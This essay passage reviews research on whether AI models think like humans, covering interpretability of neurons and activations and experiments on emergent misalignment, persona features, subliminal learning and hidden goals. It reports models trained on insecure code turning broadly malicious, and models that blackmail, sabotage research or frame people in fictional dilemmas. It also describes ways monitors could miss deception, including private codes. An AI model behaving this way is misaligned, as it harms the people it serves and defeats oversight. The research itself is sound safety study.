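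In the *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues anticipate part of the complaint about theory. They write that the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory, and they show how Centaur might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers gave the data to another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people go with the majority and use the best expert to break ties. This hypothesis fitted the choices better than the existing theories but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes followed the best expert against the majority. A human-readable formula that mixed the two strategies fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

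That is a good use for a predictor, and it would work even if Centaur were nothing like a mind, but it doesn't address the point about the 256 digits. For the alien-minds thesis, Centaur mainly shows that a little training can make a language model's choices predict people's choices much better, which doesn't settle how the model produces them.

### Predicting brain activity

In a more direct comparison, people read sentences in a brain scanner and a model processes the same sentences. Researchers then fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tried this with 43 language models. The best model predicted nearly all the explainable variation in one set of scans.

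The explainable variation excludes noise in the scans, which no method could predict. If the highest possible correlation is 0.3, a model that reaches it accounts for all the explainable variation but only 9% of the total. The formula can also select the useful numbers from thousands inside the model and ignore the rest. A good prediction therefore shows that the model contains information the brain also uses, but the model may contain a great deal of other information too.

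Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues raised a more damaging problem in 2024. Some of these studies used sentences from the same passage both to fit the formula and to test it. Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other anyway, and a crude method that used only this closeness in time did better than the language models. Some studies had also found that networks with random parameters predict brain activity surprisingly well, but this result depended largely on simple features such as sentence length and position.

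There are two good replies. Greta Tuckute and colleagues had already used 1,000 separate sentences from varied sources, which avoids the problem with passages. They also used a GPT model to pick new sentences that should make the brain's language areas respond very strongly or hardly at all, and the sentences worked as intended in new participants. In 2025, in work led by Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf's group repeated its comparisons with stricter tests and found that trained models still beat untrained ones. But the link between predicting words well and predicting brain responses well faded once models became better at language than people.

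The remaining similarity is between models and the brain's language areas. People with severe damage to these areas can sometimes still do arithmetic and play chess, so a model could closely match the areas' activity without reasoning as people do. Training the model Centaur on human choices raised its correlation with the brain activity of people reading sentences by only about 0.007.

### Copying a person's conclusions

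Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whether a model can learn how a particular person thinks. They gathered the papers of 217 AI researchers. A model received a researcher's work on earlier topics and had to predict how that person would approach a problem from their newest topic. For example, a researcher who had always distrusted quick fixes would be expected to distrust them in the new topic too.

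Three doctoral students rated the results for 100 of the researchers. When GPT-5.1 had only a researcher's work on earlier topics, the students judged that it had carried over the person's way of thinking in 2% of cases. In 51% it had just imitated the earlier research, for instance by reusing a method. Giving it other papers on the newest topic raised the success rate to 4%. Training a small model on all the researchers together made its wording more like theirs but its reasoning less like theirs.

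These scores are poor, but the study didn't give human colleagues the same task for comparison. Most people would struggle to predict how an acquaintance will tackle a new problem, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately. A paper's introduction is also a tidy account written afterwards, often with help from co-authors. The study shows that models are poor at imitating how particular people think, but a model could fail at that and still think in a broadly human way.

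### How average likeness can hide strange errors

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, even within a single field. The close matches in many of these studies are compatible with this prediction, because an average may not show which questions a system gets wrong.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we should expect them both to be right on 81 and both wrong on one, so that they agree on 82. In 2020 the vision researcher Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed measuring how far the real agreement exceeds this:

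$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

| Errors in common, out of ten each | Questions on which both are right or both wrong | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |

The scores are the same in every row. Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image-recognition programs and found that errors were similar among people and among programs, but the overlap between people's errors and programs' errors was little more than chance would produce.

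Averaging over people can also make a model look more human than it is. If half of a group always chooses the left button and half always chooses the right, a model that picks at random will match the group's average but behave like no one in it. The fair standard is how well one person's answers predict another's on the same questions.

Rare errors are the hardest to catch. If a model behaves just like a person on 998 questions out of 1,000 and absurdly on the other two, it will score close to perfect on almost any overall measure of likeness. Yet a user who asks it 50 questions a day will get an absurd answer about every ten days, and will probably remember those answers better than the rest.

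## Studies of the concepts inside models

People and models mostly agree on which of three ordinary objects is the odd one out, but two systems can sort objects the same way and still represent them differently. Researchers can look for the concepts themselves by recording and altering a model's internal activity. Pierucci and colleagues make the strongest claim in this area that models differ from people. They suggest that models may contain xeno-representations, which are distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

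A new combination of familiar ideas doesn't count. Nobody has seen a centaur, but anyone who knows what a man and a horse are can understand one. An idea that people haven't had yet but would grasp once they heard it doesn't count either.

Pierucci and colleagues use invented examples. In one, a single pattern of activity responds to a deceptive promise, a musical phrase that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. "Something upsets an expectation" roughly covers all four, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact. In another example, researchers push a model's activity gradually from its pattern for love towards its pattern for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and its writing changes smoothly and repeatably. People have words for points between love and hate,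 such as affection and indifference, but none for a point halfway between love and a theorem.

### More properties than descriptions

The formal argument treats a property as a set of internal states. "The model is representing Paris" picks out all the states in which it does so. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list every possible description, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the sets one can form from an infinite collection are too numerous for any such list. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of internal states, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ all its possible properties and $\mathcal{D}$ the properties that some description picks out, then

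$$|\mathcal{D}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

where $\mathbb{N}$ is the set of counting numbers. Some properties must therefore lack a description.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ properties. One could describe any property by listing its states, but the list might be impractically long. Even ten light switches have 1,024 states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. There are only about $10^{286}$ strings of 200 letters and spaces, so fewer than one in $10^{21}$ of these properties has a description that short.

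In a model, as in a brain, the properties that matter are the ones the system uses. Nobody thinks that ten light switches have alien concepts, because nothing depends on most of their properties. Pierucci and colleagues therefore define a representation as something that tracks a regularity across many contexts and affects what the model computes. They also expect a large overlap with human concepts, since models learn mostly from human writing. The counting argument shows that xeno-representations are possible, but not that training produces them.

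### Finding a pattern before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues propose locating a pattern inside a model first and interpreting it later. The discovery of helium followed a similar order. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in sunlight that matched no known element. They could measure it and look for it again, and they named its source helium, but chemists didn't find the gas on Earth until 1895.

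A researcher would start by finding a pattern of activity that recurs across many prompts, then change it and see whether anything else changes:

$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

Here $Z$ is the pattern, $\delta$ is the push the researcher gives it, and $Y$ is a measurable consequence, such as which tool the model picks. The word $do$ means the researcher sets the pattern directly instead of waiting for it to occur. A big enough push in any direction may disturb a model, so the researcher also has to try random pushes of the same size. Anyone who tries thousands of patterns and consequences will find some striking pairs by chance, so the final test needs fresh data.

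The researcher would only then try to interpret the pattern. The best candidates for xeno-representations would be patterns that have stable effects but that different interpretation methods describe badly or in conflicting ways.

A failed interpretation may only mean that the tools were poor. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example. One unit in a language model responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. A candidate xeno-representation becomes more convincing each time a better tool fails to make sense of it, but a still better tool might succeed.

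### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could have good evidence of a mind too alien to interpret. In his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", he asked what would show that a creature had concepts if we couldn't translate anything it said. We treat noises as speech when we can match them to beliefs and wishes that make sense in the circumstances. To do that, we have to assume the speaker is right about most simple things, so we take a remark made in the rain as more likely to be about rain than sunshine. If no translation works, we have no reason to think the noises are speech.

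Davidson thought that even partial differences were hard to identify. If someone calls a whale a fish, they may have an odd belief about whales or a broader concept of fish, and what they say may fit either explanation.

Davidson's argument is a good one against the claim that a language model's whole mind is beyond interpretation. But Pierucci and colleagues claim only that some of the distinctions a model makes might be uninterpretable, even though it otherwise writes good English. They can also locate a pattern and measure its effects without deciding whether the model has a mind. Davidson's challenge becomes harder to answer when they say that the pattern has a meaning. A car's gearbox has stable states with large effects on the car, and none of them is a concept. To show that a pattern has a meaning, a researcher has to show that it tracks something, but then the researcher can say at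 least roughly what it tracks. Stronger evidence that a pattern has a meaning therefore leaves less room for it to be completely alien.

It could still be partly beyond us. Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in 1986 by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They couldn't understand much of what other adults think about, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Nagel's reply seems right to me about human limits, though these people would recognise other adults as thinkers because they understood so much else about them. Whales are a real example. Pierucci and colleagues note that sperm whales' calls are structured by rhythm and tempo, but that much of what the calls communicate remains unknown. We don't doubt that whales have minds, because we can make sense of how they hunt and look after their calves.

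### Looking under the streetlight

Much research on models can find only the concepts that researchers already know to look for. To build a probe, for example, researchers label sentences as true or false and train a small classifier to use the model's internal activity to tell the two groups apart. A probe may show that the model distinguishes truth from falsehood, but it can't find a distinction for which nobody has written labels. Studies that search for character traits people already have names for, such as sycophancy, have the same limitation.

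*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that start from a given concept from reverse engineering, which starts from the network's own parts. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, but that may be because they mostly look for familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this puzzle to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no aliens in such a large universe.

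Researchers may even find familiar concepts where there are none. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and the standard analysis of the time didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A familiar label or an unfamiliar pattern is therefore weak evidence until someone has tried the same method on an untrained network.

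### Chess ideas from a machine

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed it for concepts that chess players already use, such as king safety, and found many of them. In a study first posted in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead started from AlphaZero's play. They compared lines it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the two.

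They then kept a direction only if a second network could learn its idea from example positions and the idea was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

With only four players, some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The grandmasters may also have found their own reasons for the same moves. Still, the study suggests that people can learn at least some ideas from a system trained without human games. A language model's training gives it far more in common with us. The study provides little evidence about ideas that people can't learn, because its first test was meant to remove ideas that were hard to teach.

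The study also shows why "no human concept" is ambiguous. It could mean that people don't have the concept yet or that they could never have it. Few people before the seventeenth century could have made sense of a 30% chance of rain, but weather forecasts now routinely give one. Only concepts that people could never acquire would make the difference between machine and human cognition permanent, and Pierucci and colleagues explicitly avoid calling any representation permanently unknowable.

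### Whether separate models arrive at the same concepts

If the structure of the world favours certain concepts, different networks should arrive at similar ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They compared language models given captions with vision models given the matching pictures. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model represented most similarly to it, and measured how much the two lists overlapped.

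Better language models tended to agree more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the lists shared fewer than two items in ten. This was still far above chance, since two random lists of ten drawn from about 1,000 items would score about 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić later found that model size affects such measures. After they corrected for it, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, though models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that models converge on these neighbour relationships. In the same way, two people who draw a city from memory may both put the bakery next to the bank but put the station in different places.

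Two models could share a distinction that no person makes, so agreement between models doesn't mean their concepts match human ones. Pierucci and colleagues mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match the responses of human brains. If so, the best place to look for alien concepts is among the features that only one model has.

Some kinds of training might also pull models away from human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which artificial agents developed their own signals for a shared task and did it almost perfectly, but people found the signals hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents started with human language, but their messages drifted away from it when the reward depended only on the task. Those experiments mostly concerned messages, but some evidence suggests that a shared code also changes how agents represent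 what they see. The drift would not have to last, because developers could slow it by rewarding agents for staying readable.

### How much people can read from single neurons

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that produces one number. For a long time, interpreting neurons one at a time seemed hopeless. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

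Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to reconstruct a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The reconstructions lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing a model's activity at one layer with such a reconstruction usually made the model as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

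Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. He counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity separately, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many of the odd mixtures make sense once their history is known. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The English word "mouse" came to cover both an animal and a computer accessory in much the same way, though someone who saw only the final result might call the neuron's category alien.

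Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. A better test is whether a description lets someone predict what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study co-written by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the Qwen model's predictions worse, and replaced the missing activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. Where the neurons had fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

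The missing 27% measures how much a description in ordinary language leaves out. Some of it may reflect distinctions that have no name, but it could just as well come from vague descriptions or a poor simulation. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its effect on the output connects them, since it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fired never mentioned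 the name.

Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using such readings to detect harmful text. Neurons that the researchers chose by their apparent meaning did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that the readings are partly right but incomplete.

Understanding each neuron in a model isn't enough to understand the whole model. In Tigges and colleagues' model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the loss by just 2.9%. That result came from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. The parts of Claude's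 method for adding are also easy to name, such as "ends in 6", though few people would combine them the way Claude does.

It is also unknown whether the results hold for the leading companies' private models, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. If they do, they are evidence against models having mostly alien concepts, but not against models having a few alien concepts or combining ordinary ones in strange ways.

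Human brains don't strictly match one neuron to one concept either. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but many neurons in the front of the brain respond to mixtures of things. So whether a model's neurons each respond to a single concept doesn't settle whether its cognition is like ours.

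### Turning activity into text

Newer tools describe a model's activity in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a vector from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic explains that researchers use this indirect measure because they can't grade the descriptions directly without knowing what the vector encodes.

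They score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average of all the vectors. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the rebuilt vectors give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few paragraphs of English can capture most of the measurable variation in these vectors. The rest may be noise, detail that the text had no room for, or something that English can't express. The score doesn't distinguish between these, and a small part of the variation could strongly affect what the model does.

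This method has a subtler form of the streetlight problem. The reward does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the writer for drifting too far. These steps keep the descriptions readable, but they would also push the tool to describe an alien concept in familiar words.

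One experiment suggests that the words in the tool's descriptions aren't just a code. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the tool's description indicated that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, changed the carrots and the rhyme to match, and converted the edited text back into model activity. When they applied this activity strongly enough, the model stopped ending on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

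The descriptions also contain errors. Given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king who isn't in the text. It usually gets the theme right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Attempts to read human brains have a similar weakness. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues turned brain scans of people listening to stories into text that often kept the gist but got many of the words wrong.

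Other tools also depend on human language. *LatentQA* trains a decoder on questions and answers about a model's activity, so the decoder learns from example answers. The Jacobian lens, the method behind Anthropic's study of a "global workspace" in language models, finds words that a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Both versions answer in words from the model's vocabulary, so neither can supply a word for a concept that has none.

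### Giving up on a complete account

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

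Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that turning its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

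A system with billions of parameters would be hard to explain even if every part had a familiar name, so the failure to explain a whole model isn't evidence that its concepts are alien. But the change of plan affects who will look for concepts without names. A safety monitor has to detect things people already worry about, such as deception or hiding a forbidden action. Pierucci and colleagues' experiments would start with patterns that nobody has a reason to worry about yet, which makes them harder to justify to a team with 18 months to show results.

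## Experiments on where an assistant's character comes from

If an assistant's friendly character were a mask over something with strange aims of its own, as in the shoggoth drawing, Anthropic's monitors might miss it because nobody would know what to look for. Researchers can't observe a model's motives directly, but they can change its behaviour in one narrow respect and see what else changes.

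### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain these experiments with the persona selection model, in which post-training selects the Assistant from the many characters a base model can simulate. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant's character, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give that reply to that request.

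Marks and colleagues leave open how much this explains, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a shoggoth that plays the Assistant to further its own aims, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors, though the shoggoth isn't human. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to the character rather than the network.

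The router is an intermediate possibility, a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so the system would deceive people without any character lying. A monitor trained to detect lying characters might miss this.

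### Insecure code and broad malice

In the insecure-code experiment of early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security hole. In an example from the LessWrong discussion of Marks and colleagues' post, a user building an app for patients receives code that loads their insurance data with a function documented as unsafe for untrusted data.

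The resulting broad malice, known as emergent misalignment, included praising dictators and recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it appeared in 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports.

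The persona selection model explains the difference with Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues also used to explain GPT-4's decoding errors. Each character's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that it would give the reply seen in training. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters, and training shows it adding security holes nobody asked for.

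| Character | Share before training | Chance of adding a hole unasked | Share after one example | Share after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 98% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Careless | 1.9% | 5% | 39% | 16% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 21% | 84% |

If a teacher asks for insecure code, all three characters will write it about equally often, so the reply is no evidence of which one wrote it, and their shares don't change.

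The calculation also shows that real training doesn't follow the rule strictly. Under the rule, the malicious character would have nearly the whole share after 6,000 examples, yet the real model answered most questions harmlessly. A malicious person gives plenty of harmless answers too, but Marks and colleagues also think the strict version of the idea goes too far.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair, which also made it broadly malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared 2.1 million of the model's internal features before and after this training. The feature with the most control over the malice, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original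 GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It wasn't generally malicious until they trained it on bad advice. Someone who believes in the shoggoth might say that the bad advice removed the mask, but refusal training is part of that mask, and leaving it out didn't reveal a malicious character. The researchers also found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the malice from a model trained on insecure code. This is easy to understand if training selects a character, though it would also fit a shoggoth that switched masks each time it was trained.

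Their experiments with reinforcement learning are better evidence that the malicious character was already in the network. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a number, so it gave the model no malicious character to copy. The model still became malicious well beyond the subject it was trained on, and the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its chain of thought.

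Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such persona features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened a single feature in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned.

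Nadaf tried to prevent the malice instead, by finding a small set of directions in a Qwen model's activity that distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones and blocking them throughout training on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf took the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, so they may not come from pretraining.

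The same study did not reproduce the effect of asking for insecure code. Models trained on insecure code that users had not requested gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code framed as teaching material. These rates are low and come from one fairly small model, but the persona selection model relies heavily on this comparison, so the experiment needs to be repeated on more models.

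### What the Assistant shares with fictional characters

Marks and colleagues list several features that models use both for the Assistant and for characters in stories, which suggests that post-training did not build the Assistant from scratch. One is active when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about someone else facing one. Another is active when Claude Opus 4.5 withholds something it knows and when it reads about a character hiding their feelings. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for panic responds both to descriptions of panicking people and to a threat to shut the model down.

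*Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that researchers can read emotions from the activity of base models as accurately as from models with post-training, so the patterns for emotion must come from pretraining. This doesn't show that a model feels panic, since a novelist can write a convincing scene of panic without panicking. Shared features may also be easier to find than new ones, which is the streetlight problem again. Other studies have found some features that exist only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

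Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example of a dangerous AI's goal. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly reward making paperclips, so this apparent hidden motive most likely came from stories about AI.

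These results favour the view that assistants draw their motives from characters in text. They don't rule out a shoggoth, because a shoggoth that was a good enough actor could use the same features to play any part.

### A coin that lands the right way

Marks and colleagues used a coin-flip test to look for preferences in text that isn't meant to be the Assistant's. They wrote a user message that sets the Assistant a task by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant must work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model must continue it.

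In a test where heads and tails led to different tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, with the rest going to other words. The researchers made 50 versions with different tasks, swapping heads and tails, and the model usually gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task that Claude prefers. The base model it came from typically stayed near 50%.

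This result counts against the strictest operating-system view, in which post-training changes the Assistant and leaves everything else a neutral predictor. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about equal chances. The result fits the shoggoth view if the network itself has acquired preferences. It also fits a looser operating-system view, in which some of the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. A third possibility is that the network has learned to generate stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

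But the coin landed the way the Assistant would want. If there is a separate agent behind the Assistant character, in this test it shared the Assistant's preference for doing a sum over poisoning a city, which is not an alien motive.

Most of the time, there is little sign of a shoggoth outside conversations. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a chat, it treated them as part of a data file and completed the file, as a base model might have done. This result favours the operating-system view, though a shoggoth with no interest in data files would be hard to detect this way.

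### When an error counts against the theory

An AI assistant may do advanced mathematics and still say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a combination rarely seen in people. Marks and colleagues treat such errors as an author's slips. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. In either case, the author is still writing a character. It would be different if the author had used the number to send a coded message to a reader.

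The researchers explain stranger behaviour in a similar way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then changed its answer to yes and apologised. They suspect that the network predicted that the Assistant would say no to such questions but also know arithmetic, and combined the two predictions badly. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests. The researchers compare this to getting the author drunk.

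This makes the theory hard to refute by pointing to an assistant's mistakes, because it can explain humanlike mistakes as the character's and any others as the author's. Each explanation may well be right in some cases, but since the theory can account for both kinds of mistake, neither kind gives it much support.

A commenter on LessWrong made a similar complaint about emergent misalignment. Most people who write insecure code are just bad programmers, so if the trained model had stayed nice, the theory's supporters could have claimed that as a success too. One of the authors replied that the holes in the training data look far too deliberate to come from bad programming. He added that the trained model should be compared with the model before training, because malice can become more likely even if carelessness remains a common explanation. The table above shows both effects. He conceded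 that he wouldn't have counted a lack of malice as strong evidence against the theory, which partly supports the complaint.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The persona selection model can explain this result, but it could not have explained well why the trained model became ruder or worse at arithmetic, if that had happened. As the commenter said, though, a surprising prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards.

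The theory's riskiest predictions are about motives. If a model competently pursued, across many situations, a goal that no character in its training text would have, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But the theory compares the network to an author and the assistant to a character, which leaves much of the rest of the alien-minds thesis intact. The network's ways of adding numbers or reading letters are still odd, even if the character it plays has ordinary wishes.

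### Traits passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. In one test, where the teacher had been told it loved owls, the student's rate of naming owls as its favourite animal rose from 12% to about 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher told it loved cats have also named cats as their favourite.

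Under the persona selection model, training on a text makes an assistant more like the sort of person who would write it, but nobody would guess that a cat lover wrote "845, 778, 982". The trait also mostly failed to pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models, so the numbers can't contain a message that any capable model could read. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start out identical, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. Human character doesn't spread through unrelated material in this way, even between identical twins.

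The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in small open models when they used LoRA, a common way to save computation by training a compact add-on to the network, but not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the introductory text. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same text as its training, and 12.9% when the test had no such text, close to the 8.9% of an untrained student. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so LoRA may not explain those results.

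Another result is awkward for the idea that training on insecure code only changes which character the Assistant is. If that were all it changed, a model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer 30 moral questions as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. After training on insecure code, it did so for 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code.

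The characters also became less consistent. Each one answered every question ten times, and in 109 of 3,000 cases the highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none in the original model. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the model hadn't got worse at everything. The training apparently damaged the network's ability to play characters, as well as making it play a nastier one. The network can still be compared to an author, but the idea that training only selects from an intact set of characters is too simple.

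### How far a trained character carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an assistant that behaves well in training will behave well elsewhere. The researchers used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

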